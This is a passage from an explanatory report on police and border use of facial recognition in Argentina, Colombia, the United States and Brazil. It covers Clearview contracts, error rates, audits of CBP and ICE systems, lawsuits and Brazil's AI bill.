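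The cybercrime directorate took part in buying both Maltego and Clearview. The two products match tasks assigned to the UIAAS, but the purchase records don't show that the unit uses them.

The City's six purchases cost nearly US$48 million, mostly for cameras, storage and network connections. One of them, in November 2025, included Clearview. In March 2026 the City told the researchers that neither its government nor its police were using Clearview, because court orders had suspended facial recognition. That reason may no longer apply, since the suspension has reportedly been lifted and the City may use Clearview in a restarted system.

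### The questions the ministry declined to answer

The researchers filed three information requests with the national ministry and one with the City. All four received replies, most of them partial. The table covers the main subjects of the requests to the ministry.

| Subject | What the ministry disclosed | Reason given for withholding the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Work of the UIAAS | Rules in preparation; no active systems or records in four forces | None reported |
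| Face recognition | Federal Police specialists use it in court cases | National security exception in the access law |
| Monitoring of social media | Nothing in its first reply | Secrecy of intelligence activities |
| Filming of protests | Police use video cameras, body cameras and drones | National security, for how they process and store drone images |

The ministry's reason for withholding information about its social media monitoring is hard to reconcile with its own rules. Its May 2024 protocol presents monitoring open sources as police crime prevention, and a 2025 decree lets the Federal Police do it without a judge's permission. Yet when asked about this work, the ministry relied on a law that protects intelligence agencies. Police have good reason to hide which accounts they are watching, but disclosing the number of accounts, the kinds of crime involved and the rules for deleting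 data would reveal much less to a suspect.

The ministry's answer about face recognition was more informative. It said that specialists with court authorisation search for faces in evidence from existing investigations, that the software's result is only one element in the specialist's opinion, and that the system does not run live on the streets. These rules, if police follow them, are much better safeguards than Buenos Aires had for its fugitive system. But the ministry described them in June 2025, four months before it bought the Clearview licence, and Amnesty International found no evidence of the rules under which officials use Clearview.

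In September 2025 the security minister, Patricia Bullrich, said that the ministry's new drones had no facial recognition and were not for use at demonstrations, but the researchers found television footage from March of that year of federal police flying one at a protest outside Congress. In a police video from February 2026, also filmed at a demonstration, officers explained that the drones' zoom makes it easier to recognise faces in the images afterwards. The drones themselves seem unable to recognise faces, as the minister said, but that offers protesters little protection if police can run the images through other software later.

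The researchers and local organisations also used Google Street View to map cameras around Congress, because the City does not disclose their locations. They assumed a 35-metre range for the rotating cameras and found that the cameras covered the whole square where protests usually take place. The map shows where police could film a crowd, but not whether they run face recognition on the footage.

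### What 21 interviews can show

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful activities, such as protests, because they fear being watched. To study it, the researchers interviewed 21 residents of Buenos Aires between October and December 2025, 13 individually and eight in groups. The interviewees included journalists, photographers, union representatives, students, pensioners and human rights activists. Four belonged to Amnesty International's own youth group.

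Everyone interviewed believed that the authorities had watched them or at least knew who they were, but they reacted in different ways:

- Ana Tapia belongs to a group of pensioners who march to Congress every Wednesday. She said they had changed their strategies but had not stopped.
- Matías Darabós, who records police abuses at marches, stopped going to some of them after police kicked him.
- A media worker went to fewer protests mainly for fear of tear gas or injury. Surveillance felt more abstract.
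- Two migrants stopped protesting because they feared reprisals such as losing their immigration status.
- Several young people posted less or made their accounts private, mostly because of abuse from other users.

The migrants' case is the clearest evidence that identification itself can deter people. Under a December 2023 protocol, police who identify foreigners with temporary residence at a road blockade send their details to the immigration authority, which gave the migrants a reason to avoid even peaceful protests. Most of the others described surveillance together with police violence, so the interviews cannot separate the effects of the two.

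The media worker also said they had learned that officials had included them in a mass request for data, and that there was evidence of several checks on their biometric data. The media worker decided not to sue for fear of reprisals against their family. Courts can review only the cases people bring, so the number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of unauthorised searches.

Interviews like these help researchers learn how surveillance might change behaviour, including in ways they had not thought of. One photographer, for example, said some protesters no longer wanted her to take their picture. But the interviews cannot show how common such changes are or whether fewer people went to protests.

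The way the researchers chose the 21 people is a bigger problem than the small number. They chose people from groups with unusual exposure to the police, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how many residents feel watched, and they probably overstate it. If the sample had been random, its unanimity would have been strong evidence that at least 87% of residents felt the same. The interviews may also miss people who gave up activism and were no longer in touch with any organisation. They support Amnesty International's claim of a "widespread belief" in state surveillance among the people it spoke to, but not across the city.

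A survey experiment could estimate how face recognition affects a city's residents' willingness to protest. Researchers could describe a planned protest to a random sample of residents, tell half of them that police would run face recognition on the video, and ask everyone whether they would go. Both groups would have the same fears about violence, so any difference in their answers would be due to the face recognition. The estimate would be imperfect because people do not always do what they say they will in surveys.

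### How Clearview's search works

Clearview's database contains photographs the company has copied from news sites, public social media, police mugshot sites and other open sources, whereas a fugitive watch list should include only people a court has named. A match often leads to a social media profile that reveals the person's name, location and relatives, according to TIME's *A Controversial Facial-Recognition Company Quietly Expands Into Latin America*.

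Clearview said its database held more than 50 billion images in mid-2024 and more than 70 billion by late 2025. Herrera Durán (2026) reported in *Clearview AI* that it had passed 100 billion by December 2026, an average of about 12 images for every person on Earth.

The size of Clearview's database helps investigators find people, but it also produces more lookalikes. At the illustrative city's false match rate of 2.5 in a billion, a search that compared a face separately with each of 100 billion images would produce about 250 false matches, some of them probably different pictures of the same stranger. Clearview would need a far stricter setting to be useful, and that would miss more of the right people. The remaining false matches would be the lookalikes that reviewers find hardest to reject.

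The three kinds of failure take a different form in a face search:

- **False match.** The software finds a lookalike, who may become a suspect in a crime in another city or country. This is most dangerous when the real offender has no pictures online, because any match will then be a stranger.
- **Record error.** The software finds the right face, but the web page has the wrong name, or someone has used the photograph for a fake profile. Nobody maintains these pages for the police, so there is no equivalent of a court that can correct a warrant.
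- **Unauthorised search.** An officer looks up a neighbour, a journalist or a protester. A watch list at least limits whom the system can find, whereas Clearview can find almost anyone with a public photograph.

Unauthorised searches have already happened in the United States. TIME reported that a police officer in Indiana resigned in June 2024 after using Clearview for personal searches. Amnesty International cites a press report that New York police got around a ban on facial recognition to identify a pro-Palestinian student protester.

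Data protection authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined Clearview. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million for collecting and processing biometric data without a valid legal basis. These decisions are about how Clearview gets its images, not how accurate it is. The law in Latin America is less settled than Hoan Ton-That, then Clearview's chief executive, suggested when he told TIME that expanding there made regulatory sense because such tools "are allowed". Argentina's data protection law, for example, prohibits using personal data for purposes incompatible with the one for which it was collected, and people rarely post photographs online to help police identify suspects.

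Clearview's tool may also become more intrusive. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes a prototype that could extend a face search into automated research on someone's identity, background and associates. If the first match were wrong, the software would compile a file on the wrong person, and the detail in that file could make the mistake more convincing.

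### The investigators' case

Investigators have a strong argument for using face search when they have a photograph but no name. For example, a watch list cannot help them identify an abused child in a video, because the child is not on any list.

In March 2024 the International Centre for Missing and Exploited Children (ICMEC), a US nonprofit, and Clearview brought investigators from ten countries to Ecuador for a five-day operation. They searched for faces from 2,198 images and 995 videos, hundreds of them from cold cases. TIME reported that in three days they identified 110 victims and 29 offenders, and then worked to confirm the identifications. By July police had rescued 51 children and arrested eight people, according to ICMEC (2024).

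The rescues are much better evidence than a count of matches, because investigators had to find the children in person. Some of the cases were years old, so at least a few of the children would probably have remained unidentified without the tool. The operation does not establish the tool's accuracy, because the published results omit the number of wrong matches that investigators rejected and the number of victims they failed to identify. No other team worked on the same files by ordinary methods for comparison. The organisers also had reasons to publicise success, and Ton-That acknowledged that such events are "partly a marketing thing".

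The company's other claims in the article are mostly about speed. It says its software identified the person behind a death threat against a Caribbean leader in less than 24 hours. Officials on some small islands said identifying a suspect now took an hour instead of a month. Quick results are valuable when a child is in danger, but they provide little evidence of how often the software identifies the wrong person.

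The Ecuador operation also supports a policy narrower than unrestricted access. A government could allow face searches for abused children, missing people and suspects in serious crimes, and require a judge's approval for anything else. This policy would keep most of the benefit described here while ruling out searches of people at a protest.

### The Buenos Aires prosecutors' renewal

The public prosecution service of the City of Buenos Aires, which is separate from the city government, first bought Clearview in June 2025. On 29 May 2026 it began renewing the licence for another 12 months, at an estimated cost of US$32,778.90. It invited only VEC S.R.L. to bid because that company is Clearview's exclusive distributor to the prosecutors, according to Ministerio Público Fiscal de la C.A.B.A.'s *Proveído OAF 287/2026* (2026). The licence is for a team that analyses images and video in the prosecutors'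 investigation unit.

The order lists technological improvement and updating as the purpose of the renewal. It does not mention how many searches the team made in the first year, how many led to an identification, or how many were wrong. Renewal is a good time to ask for these figures, because the buyer has a year of experience and can still decide not to pay. The order also describes the database as containing "millions" of images, although the company was already advertising more than 70 billion.

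The renewal suggests that the prosecutors did not think the suspension applied to them, although the city government had cited it as the reason not to use the same product. One could reasonably treat the two differently, because the court suspended a system that scanned everyone in the street, while the prosecutors search for individual faces in investigations. Even so, residents would find it hard to know which city offices can look them up.

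### Colombia's contracts

Clearview was interested in Colombia by December 2021, when a leaked sales presentation documented its early move into the country, according to Poulson's *Narcotics arm of U.S. State Department is buying Clearview AI licenses*. Several directorates of the national police had large contracts for the service in 2023, according to Pulzo's *Policía colombiana adopta Clearview AI* (2026). The company confirmed in 2024 that it operated in Colombia. But the contracts drew wide attention only on 3 December 2026, when the newspaper El Espectador published Herrera Durán's investigation, *La Policía usa Clearview AI, herramienta multada por violar normas de protección*.

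Over four years, Colombia signed Clearview contracts worth 6 billion pesos, or about US$1.74 million. Of this, 2.56 billion pesos was for two licences for the police's criminal investigation directorate, DIJIN. These figures come from 商傳媒's *Clearview AI人臉辨識擴及美哥執法機關 哥國四年砸174萬美元引發隱私疑慮* (2026), a Taiwanese news summary that attributes them to the Latin American Center for Investigative Journalism. The metropolitan police in Bogotá and in Cúcuta, on the border with Venezuela, also use the software.

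Colombia's average of about US$435,000 a year is 13 times what Argentina's security ministry paid for its one-year licence. Colombia probably has many more users, but the price of a licence is hard to judge without knowing how many people can use it and for how long. The number of users also affects oversight, because a supervisor can review the searches of five specialists much more easily than those of hundreds of officers.

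DIJIN's contract bars the supplier from naming the police or the directorate in any publicity. Police may have ordinary reasons for this, such as not wanting to appear in advertisements or reveal their methods. The clause does not stop the police from publishing how often they use the tool.

More seriously, the Attorney General's Office replied that it had no formal agreement, operating rules or guidelines with the police on how Clearview is used. Prosecutors direct criminal investigations in Colombia, so they need to know when a face search has produced a suspect and how much weight to give the result. The police may have internal rules, but these are a weak safeguard for a defendant if prosecutors have not agreed to them.

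#### Licences from the US embassy

In 2026 the US State Department's office for narcotics and law enforcement at the embassy in Bogotá also sought to buy two one-year Clearview licences, one for five users and one for ten, to donate to the Colombian police. Biometric Update's *State Department moves to buy Clearview AI licenses for Colombia police* reports that the notice did not disclose the value or the kinds of cases officers would use the tool for. The embassy required at least eight hours of training and a confidentiality agreement between the supplier and the police.

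The licences were for the police directorate for protection and special services, whose work ranges from protecting children to guarding officials and infrastructure. Poulson notes that its organisation chart also includes counter-intelligence. The notice did not specify which task the embassy intended the licences for, though searching for a missing child would require very different rules from investigating someone who criticises a minister.

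Checks on public spending can also miss donated software. A Colombian auditor who looked only at the police budget would miss these 15 users. To show how many people have access, the police would have to list donated licences as well as purchased ones.

### The records an auditor would need

The purchase records do not show whether police used Clearview lawfully or identified the right people. An auditor needs a record of every search, including those that found nothing, to check either.

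| Record of each search | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|
| Officer's name, date and time | Who searched, and whether colleagues share accounts |
| Photograph and where it came from | Whether it belongs to the case and is clear enough to use |
| Case number and legal authority | Whether the officer was allowed to search |
| Faces returned, with scores and web links | Whether the officer overlooked other plausible matches |
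| Evidence used to confirm the match | Whether police relied on the software alone |
| Final result | How often the search helped, failed or led to the wrong person |

An officer could look up a neighbour by entering the number of any open case, so the auditor would have to compare the photograph with the case file. Checking every search this way would be slow, but a random sample would be enough. If one search in 100 were improper, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

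The police should not hold the only copy of the search log. Clearview evidently counts searches, since it reported more than two million by 2024, and a contract could require it to give its own record to an auditor. The auditor could compare the two records and notice if someone had deleted an entry. The auditor would also need the police's case numbers to check the purpose of each search, which was missing from the millions of queries listed in the Buenos Aires registry log.

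Defence lawyers need some of the same information. In 2026 a judge in Washington, D.C. ordered prosecutors to disclose more about how a Clearview search had led to a shooting suspect's arrest, according to Biometric Update's *Judge orders disclosure of Clearview AI role in DC facial recognition arrest*. Such an order can expose a bad match before a conviction only if the defence knows that police ran a search. Police in Argentina and Colombia could solve this by recording every face search in the case file, even when they later find other evidence.

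An auditor could also run a black-box test of Clearview's accuracy with two groups of volunteers, one with photographs online and one without. Searches for the first group would show how often the software misses someone it should find. Any match for the second group would be a false match, unless the search found a photograph the volunteer did not know about.

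## Border agencies: face matching of migrants and travellers

Border agencies mostly check foreigners, who may not speak the local language and may leave or be deported before a court can hear a complaint. Al Sur's late-2025 survey of facial recognition in Latin America includes some migration control systems, but the inspection in Buenos Aires, the Brazilian counts and the trials in Montevideo and Bogotá all concerned policing. In the United States, public auditors have examined border face matching for years, and many of the people these systems check come from Latin America.

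Governments also share migrants' data. Through the BITMAP program, US immigration authorities equip officers in partner countries, including Panama, to take migrants' fingerprints and photographs and check them against US databases. An error in those databases can therefore cause trouble for someone at a Panamanian border post, where officers cannot correct it. An auditor in either country would see only that country's part of the exchange.

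### Confirming an identity and searching a list

In one-to-one matching, the software checks a claimed identity by comparing the traveller's face with a single photograph, usually the one in the passport's chip. In one-to-many matching, it searches a collection of photographs, called a gallery, to find out who someone is.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport checkpoints, tried two kinds of face matching with volunteers. *Facial Recognition Technology*, an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, describes the trials. In Los Angeles in 2018, travellers scanned their passports at an automated gate, which opened if their face matched the photo on the passport's chip. In New York in 2017, the software searched for each traveller among photos of the people on that day's flights from the terminal.

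The same error has different consequences at a passport gate and in a search of a large database. A false match at the gate lets an impostor through, while in a search it can give an innocent person somebody else's name and immigration record. A missed match delays an honest traveller at the gate, but in a search it may only leave the person unidentified.

False matches usually increase with the size of the gallery, so the error rates are not interchangeable either. In a 2019 test at US departure gates, software searching galleries built from passenger lists matched travellers to the wrong person 0.0092% of the time, or about once in 11,000 searches. If a gallery held 200 faces, that would be roughly one false match in 2.2 million comparisons. US immigration officers now use a phone app that draws on databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning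 App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). Comparing one face with each of those images at the same setting would produce about 550 false matches.

The app presumably uses a stricter setting or searches only some of the images. The airport test was also easier, because almost everyone at the gate was on the passenger list. A person stopped in the street may not be in the database, in which case any match is false.

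### CBP One and the photograph step

From January 2023 to January 2025, asylum seekers at the US-Mexico border generally had to book an appointment through CBP One, a phone app run by US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). The app offered 1,450 appointments a day, and more than 765,000 people had booked one by the end of July 2024, according to *DHS Watchdog Highlights Flaws in the CBP One Interview Scheme*, an article by the Center for Immigration Studies, which is critical of the program.

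Applicants using the CBP One app took a selfie and a short video, according to EPIC, a US privacy group. The video was for a liveness check, meant to confirm that a real person, not a picture, was in front of the phone. CBP's face matching system, the Traveler Verification Service, then compared the selfie with other photographs. The app also recorded the applicant's location, and CBP looked for adverse records before the person arrived at one of eight border crossings, according to Biometric Update's *CBP One app found to have issues vetting users, security vulnerabilities*. Applicants submitted their images before entering the United States, so CBP could hold images of people who never entered.

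#### The reported failures

The Guardian's *Facial recognition bias frustrates Black asylum applicants to US, advocates say* (2023) reports that, according to aid groups, the app was failing to register many people with darker skin. The Border Chronicle's *Facing Bias* describes the same problem among Haitian and African applicants in the Mexican cities of Reynosa and Tijuana. In May 2023, Lawyers for Civil Rights (2023) complained to the US government on behalf of Haitian families that the app disproportionately rejected photos of darker-skinned people and that some of its instructions were not fully translated.

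Erika Pinheiro of the aid group Al Otro Lado said in the BBC's *At US border, tech issues plague new migrant applications* that some applicants used the lights of construction sites to take their pictures. She thought weak internet connections and poor phones probably contributed too. That makes the cause harder to identify, because Haitian applicants may have had older phones than others as well as darker skin.

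Defense Daily reported that a CBP official told Congress the fault was in the app's liveness check, not in face matching, and that CBP had fixed it. Lawmakers said they were still hearing of problems. If the official was right, a low error rate for face matching would not have helped these applicants, because their photographs never reached that step. Either fault could keep an asylum seeker from getting an appointment.

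Tests by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes CBP and TSA, provide some indirect evidence. In tests of CBP technologies, face matching succeeded 98% of the time for people with darker skin and more than 99% of the time for people with lighter skin, according to MeriTalk, so it failed at least twice as often for darker-skinned people. But the tests were designed to detect differences of five percentage points or more, according to ExecutiveGov, so a gap of about one point could be due to chance. In a TSA prototype, as with CBP One, the problem arose before matching. The software found the face in the photograph only 88% to 97% of the time, though the matching itself worked well.

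#### What the inspector general found

The department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, reviewed the app in 2024. DHS OIG's *CBP Did Not Thoroughly Plan for CBP One Risks* concludes that CBP did not formally assess the technological risks before opening the app to asylum seekers. CBP did not initially consider the design of the liveness check, the capacity of its servers, the translations or whether people would have an equal chance of getting an appointment. Early users faced crashes, frequent error messages and language barriers.

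FedScoop reported that demand also overwhelmed the system, which produced more error messages. Overload is thus a third possible explanation for the failed photographs, along with skin tone and low-quality phones. It should affect everyone, though, so it cannot easily explain a difference between groups unless some groups had worse connections.

CBP could have separated these causes by recording every attempt, the phone model and the step where any failure occurred. It could then have compared Haitian and Venezuelan applicants who used the same phone model at the same time of day. Appointment totals cannot be used to separate the causes because they leave out everyone who gave up.

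CBP accepted all three of the inspector general's recommendations. One remains open, on checking its apps regularly for security weaknesses.

### GAO's audit of airport and border cameras

GAO examined CBP's face matching from May 2019 to September 2020. Its staff visited airports in Atlanta, Las Vegas and Orlando, a cruise port in Florida and the land crossing at Nogales, Arizona. They watched passengers board five flights, read test reports and interviewed officials, an airline and privacy groups. They chose the sites to see different kinds of equipment, so their observations cannot be used to estimate how common problems were nationally.

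The accuracy figures came from a test of departures in May and June 2019 by a CBP unit independent of the program. The software correctly matched 98% of the travellers who were photographed, compared with a required 90%, and its false match rate was below 0.01%, compared with a permitted 0.1%. But the cameras photographed only about 80% of the foreigners they were supposed to, compared with a target of 97%. Cameras broke down, and airline staff waved some families and wheelchair users past to speed up boarding. The travellers who were photographed may have been easier to match than those who were missed.

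Averages also hid local failures. On one of the five flights, the software could not match about a quarter of the travellers because of poor cameras and lighting. CBP checked two randomly chosen flights per airport each week, so a similar fault could have gone unnoticed for weeks. CBP had found negligible differences in accuracy by age, sex and nationality, but it had no data on race.

The auditors also found that travellers often could not find out what CBP was doing with their faces. CBP's website omitted the trials at Nogales and San Luis, Arizona, which had begun in 2018. At a gate in Las Vegas, staff had kept the signs in storage for about two months. Privacy groups said officers and airline staff had warned people that they could face longer waits or be denied boarding if they refused a photograph.

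US citizens could opt out, and CBP was to delete their photographs within 12 hours. Foreigners aged 14 to 79 generally could not refuse a CBP check, and the department could keep their photographs for up to 75 years, so a mistake in their files could remain there for the rest of their lives.

GAO's *Facial Recognition* (2020), the audit's web page, tracks its five recommendations. GAO has closed all of them, but CBP carried out only four.

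| Problem | What CBP did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete information about locations and opting out | Listed the locations on a new website and trained call centre staff | Implemented |
| Missing or hidden signs | Surveyed its sites and sent out new signs | Implemented |
| Only one airline partner audited | Wrote an audit plan and made ten assessments in three years | Implemented |
| Too few travellers photographed | Removed the 97% target | Not implemented |
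| No warning when performance fell too low | Set up automatic reports and outage alerts | Implemented |

CBP dropped the target because it could not make airlines photograph everyone and did not have enough officers for every gate. This is reasonable, but the program exists to confirm that foreigners have left, and every missed photograph leaves a departure unconfirmed. The audit plan is also modest. CBP had more than 20 commercial partners in 2020, so at four assessments a year it would take over five years to check each one once.

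The department's testing director found that the departure system gave CBP no clear, measurable benefit in its existing airport work, which would normally have led to a rating of "not operationally effective". But because the system could improve records of visa overstays, the director created a new rating, "potential to be operationally effective", and the department approved full deployment. By July 2022 the system was checking departures at 32 airports, and CBP was using face matching for arrivals at every international airport, according to GAO.

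#### Contractors and the photographs

In a trial at a Texas border crossing, a subcontractor's employee copied travellers' photographs onto a portable drive and then to the company's network, which hackers later broke into. CBP told GAO that it had found none of the trial's images among the data the hackers posted online. But the inspector general concluded that CBP had failed to protect 184,000 face images, according to Roll Call's *Privacy of biometric data in DHS hands in doubt, inspector general says* (2020).

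CBP already prohibited contractors from removing data, and its staff were not sure an audit would have caught the weakness. Afterwards, CBP banned portable drives at its test sites. Blocking the drives technically would be safer than relying on a ban, since the employee had already ignored one rule.

TSA had a similar problem years later. *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access to passenger ID* (Kimery, 2026) reports that a vendor could view and extract images of travellers' passports and driving licences without the agency's knowledge. This does not prove that the vendor took any images. To find out whether it did, TSA would need a log that the vendor could not edit.

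### Checks on arrival

The inspector general also studied what happens when a face does not match on arrival. Officers can compare the traveller with the photograph in the passport's chip, but DHS OIG (2022) notes that this is not always possible, for example when the document is damaged. The auditors analysed all 51.1 million entries processed with face matching at airports from May 2019 to September 2021. According to HSToday, they found that CBP had followed its procedures and sent about 23,000 travellers aged 14 or over to a second inspection.

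About one in 2,200 of the 51.1 million earlier arrivals was sent for a second inspection. By March 2023, the software was matching 99.7% of air arrivals and 98.8% of people entering on foot, according to Biometric Update's *DHS audit urges upgrade of biometric vetting for noncitizens and asylum seekers*. If 0.3% of the earlier arrivals had also failed to match, there would have been about 153,000 mismatches, and officers would have resolved about 130,000 of them without a second inspection. A human check seems to work much better here than on the street, because the officer can compare the traveller with a passport.

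CBP credited the technology with finding 1,767 impostors by April 2023. Even if all of them were among the 23,000 people sent for further checks, more than nine in ten of those people were not impostors. This is the base rate problem again, since very few travellers use another person's passport. The figures also cannot show how many impostors got through, because officers had no reason to investigate someone the software accepted.

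#### The 2025 rule on photographing foreigners

At the time of GAO's audit, the rules exempted foreigners under 14 or over 79 from the photograph requirement and limited exit programs to land crossings and up to 15 airports or seaports. A DHS rule that took effect on 26 December 2025 removed those limits and lets CBP photograph all foreigners when they enter or leave.

The 2019 test covered only foreigners in the age range set by the earlier rule, so its results are weak evidence about children, whose faces can change a lot within a few years of a passport photograph. The wider rule also does not solve the staffing problem at departure gates. CBP would need a new test that includes children and counts the travellers whom staff wave through.

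### Face-scanning phones

In June 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the United States, was using a phone app called Mobile Fortify. A leaked email told officers to use it on people whose identity they did not know, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* (2025). The app therefore searches a list for a match rather than checking a claimed identity. beSpacific's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are*, an extract from a Wired article, says the app can suggest a name but cannot confirm it.

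CBP, which developed the app, looks at identity documents when there is a problem with a match in its own checks. EPIC (2025) and other groups objected in a letter that ICE allowed officers to treat a match as definitive. Officers who do that skip the document check that seems to resolve most mismatches at airports, and they could trust a match over a valid passport.

Documents also help reveal errors in the records. The app may recognise the right person but return an immigration file that nobody has updated since that person became a citizen or resident.

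According to the department's privacy analysis, summarised by EPIC (2025), people cannot opt out of a scan, and ICE keeps the data for 15 years, even for US citizens. By contrast, the airport system was supposed to delete citizens' photographs within half a day.

There is little evidence on errors. Just Futures Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, cites a 404 Media report that the app misidentified the same woman twice. One case can't establish an error rate, but it suggests that a repeat scan is a poor way to confirm a match, because whatever caused the first error may cause another.

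The same group describes a version of the app for local police that displays an instruction to release the person or contact ICE, reportedly without detailed information. This limits how much personal data local officers see, but if they cannot see the matched photograph, they cannot reject an obvious mistake. Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech To Thousands* (2026) reports a plan to give ICE's technology to thousands of local officers.

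In *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) argue that these tools especially affect Black migrants. They describe how the tools were used in a Minnesota operation that led to an estimated 4,000 arrests. That total does not show how many arrests depended on a scan, or whether the app made more mistakes with Black people.

#### Official scrutiny

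The department had not released a policy for the app by June 2026, despite requests from Congress, according to a report described in Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues*. The report also alleges that CBP agents in Chicago scanned minors and did not ask for consent.

In February 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Department of Homeland Security's inventory of its AI systems contained the required information, but the entries include little about how well enforcement tools perform, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). An agency can fully comply with a disclosure rule without publishing error rates if the rule does not require them.

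On 4 February 2026, the DHS inspector general announced an audit of the security of biometric and personal data, according to a letter the office later sent to two senators. CyberScoop's *DHS privacy probe will focus on biometric tracking by ICE, OBIM* reports that the audit will focus on ICE and the department's biometrics office. A security audit could find leaks and improper access, but measuring how often the app misidentifies people would require a separate test.

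#### Court challenges

Illinois and Chicago sued the Department of Homeland Security in January 2026 over immigration operations in the Chicago area. They argue that the department abandoned the airport system's safeguards, such as short retention and opt-outs for citizens, when it began using face matching on city streets, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet*. The case is much broader than the face-matching app and also challenges the Border Patrol's deployment in a state with no international land border. In September, the judge heard the government's request to dismiss the case and set 17 November for a ruling, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*.

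A lawsuit in Maine alleges that the department used the app to intimidate people filming arrests, which would be unauthorised however accurate the match. In Oregon, sworn testimony in a case about warrantless arrests described how officers worked in late 2025. They used a map-based app called Elite during operations, and face matching also contributed to street arrests, according to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*. Such testimony can show how officers combine several tools, which a laboratory test of a single tool would miss.

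In October 2026, a federal judge barred immigration agents from stopping people in and around Los Angeles because they looked Latino (Matthews, 2026, *Judge blocks ICE racial profiling stops in California*). The order is preliminary, and the government has appealed. It does not address face scans, and it exempts ports of entry and border checkpoints. But it requires agents to have reasonable suspicion before they detain someone, so a face match obtained during the stop could not justify it. Scanning passers-by from a distance without detaining them might fall outside the order.

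People deported before they can sue have fewer options. They could complain to the Inter-American Commission, as Sequera did about Paraguay, but the United States has not ratified the American Convention, so the Commission could not take their case to the Inter-American Court.

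## Brazil and Argentina: proposals to ban or regulate police use

Police in Brazil and Argentina have mostly used facial recognition under ordinances, contracts and local rules, without a national law written for it. Both countries' congresses have received bills to change that. Brazil's general AI bill would ban police use, with exceptions, while an Argentine bill would allow it but open every system to audit.

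### What Brazil's data protection law leaves out

Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD, lets people see, correct and delete the data that companies and public bodies hold about them. Article 4 exempts data used solely for public security or criminal investigation, which it leaves to a separate law. Congress had not passed that law by December 2025, according to Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* (2025), a statement by the transparency group and its allies.

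A person stopped by police over a cancelled warrant therefore has no clear right under the LGPD to make police correct the entry or explain the match. That person can still sue, like the man in São Paulo who won R$5,000. The exemption also affects people police never stop, because no national statute sets detailed rules on who can go on a watch list or how long police may keep passers-by's facial data. The data protection authority, the ANPD, can ask police for an impact assessment and make recommendations, but it has much less power over them than over private companies.

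Transparência Brasil argues that, despite the exemption, the LGPD's principles still bind the police, including the rule that they collect only the data they need for a stated purpose. The ANPD took the same position in a 2023 technical note. The LGPD also requires notice to the ANPD when private companies, including contractors that run police systems, process data for public security.

Even if that reading is right, enforcement is weak. According to a document on gov.br, the federal government's website, the ANPD's rules exclude fines against public bodies, which may make those bodies more tolerant of risk.

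### The AI bill's exception for warrants

The Senate passed the AI bill, PL 2338/2023, on 10 December 2024, after senators had proposed nearly 200 amendments, Brasil de Fato (2024) reported. The bill sorts AI systems by risk, prohibiting those with "excessive risk" and requiring an impact assessment for those with high risk. The ANPD would coordinate supervision.

Article 13 puts live biometric identification in public places in the prohibited group, but lets the authorities use it to:

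- investigate a crime, if a judge has authorised it, there is reasonable evidence against the suspect, no other means of proof is available and the offence is not minor
- look for crime victims or missing people, or respond to a serious and imminent threat to someone's life or safety
- catch someone in the act of a crime punishable by more than two years in prison, if they inform a judge immediately
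- recapture fugitives and carry out arrest warrants and other restrictive court orders

The exception for arrest warrants covers the main purpose of the systems in Bahia, Rio de Janeiro and São Paulo. The warrant is already a court order, so police would not need a judge's permission to switch on the cameras. The exception also sets no minimum level of seriousness, so police could go on scanning crowds for people who owe child support, as they do in Rio and São Paulo.

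Transparência Brasil says the exceptions to the bill's ban cover every current police use of facial recognition in Brazil, and that none of the bill's governance rules apply to those uses. The gap arises because the bill requires impact assessments only for high-risk systems, and a system exempt from the ban is not automatically classed as high-risk. A citywide camera network could therefore face fewer checks than software that sorts job applications. The bill does require permitted uses to be proportionate and strictly necessary, but this requirement is weak if nobody has to show in writing that it has been met. Adding a sentence that classes every permitted use as high-risk would close most of this gap.

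The ban also applies only to live identification, so it would not stop investigators from using a face search service like Clearview.

Vilela reports that the Senate's text also bans crime prediction systems. The clause covers predictions of whether particular people or groups will offend, based on their traits or past behaviour, so it would probably not stop police from using software that ranks streets, like the forecasting tools in Montevideo and Bogotá.

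#### A slow passage through the Chamber

The bill reached the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, in March 2025, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). Data Privacy Brasil (2025) reports that a special committee held 12 public hearings on it between May and September. The deputy in charge of the text, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, later called the Senate's version "too restrictive" and said that limits on facial recognition would harm public security. His claim seems inconsistent with the breadth of the exceptions. He may have meant the requirement for a judge's approval in investigations, or uses that police have not started yet.

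On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro had not finished the report and the two houses still had to talk (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Ribeiro was still in charge of the bill on 25 August, during the election campaign (PB Agora, 2026, *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital*). Any change by the Chamber would send the text back to the Senate, so the bill is unlikely to have become law by December 2026.

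Brazil's justice ministry issued an ordinance in 2025 on AI in criminal investigation and security intelligence. A ministry can write such rules much faster than Congress can, but the next minister can rewrite them without a vote. State police forces answer to their governors, so the ministry influences them mainly through funding, which it used in 2019 to spread the cameras.

### A faster bill for streets and stations

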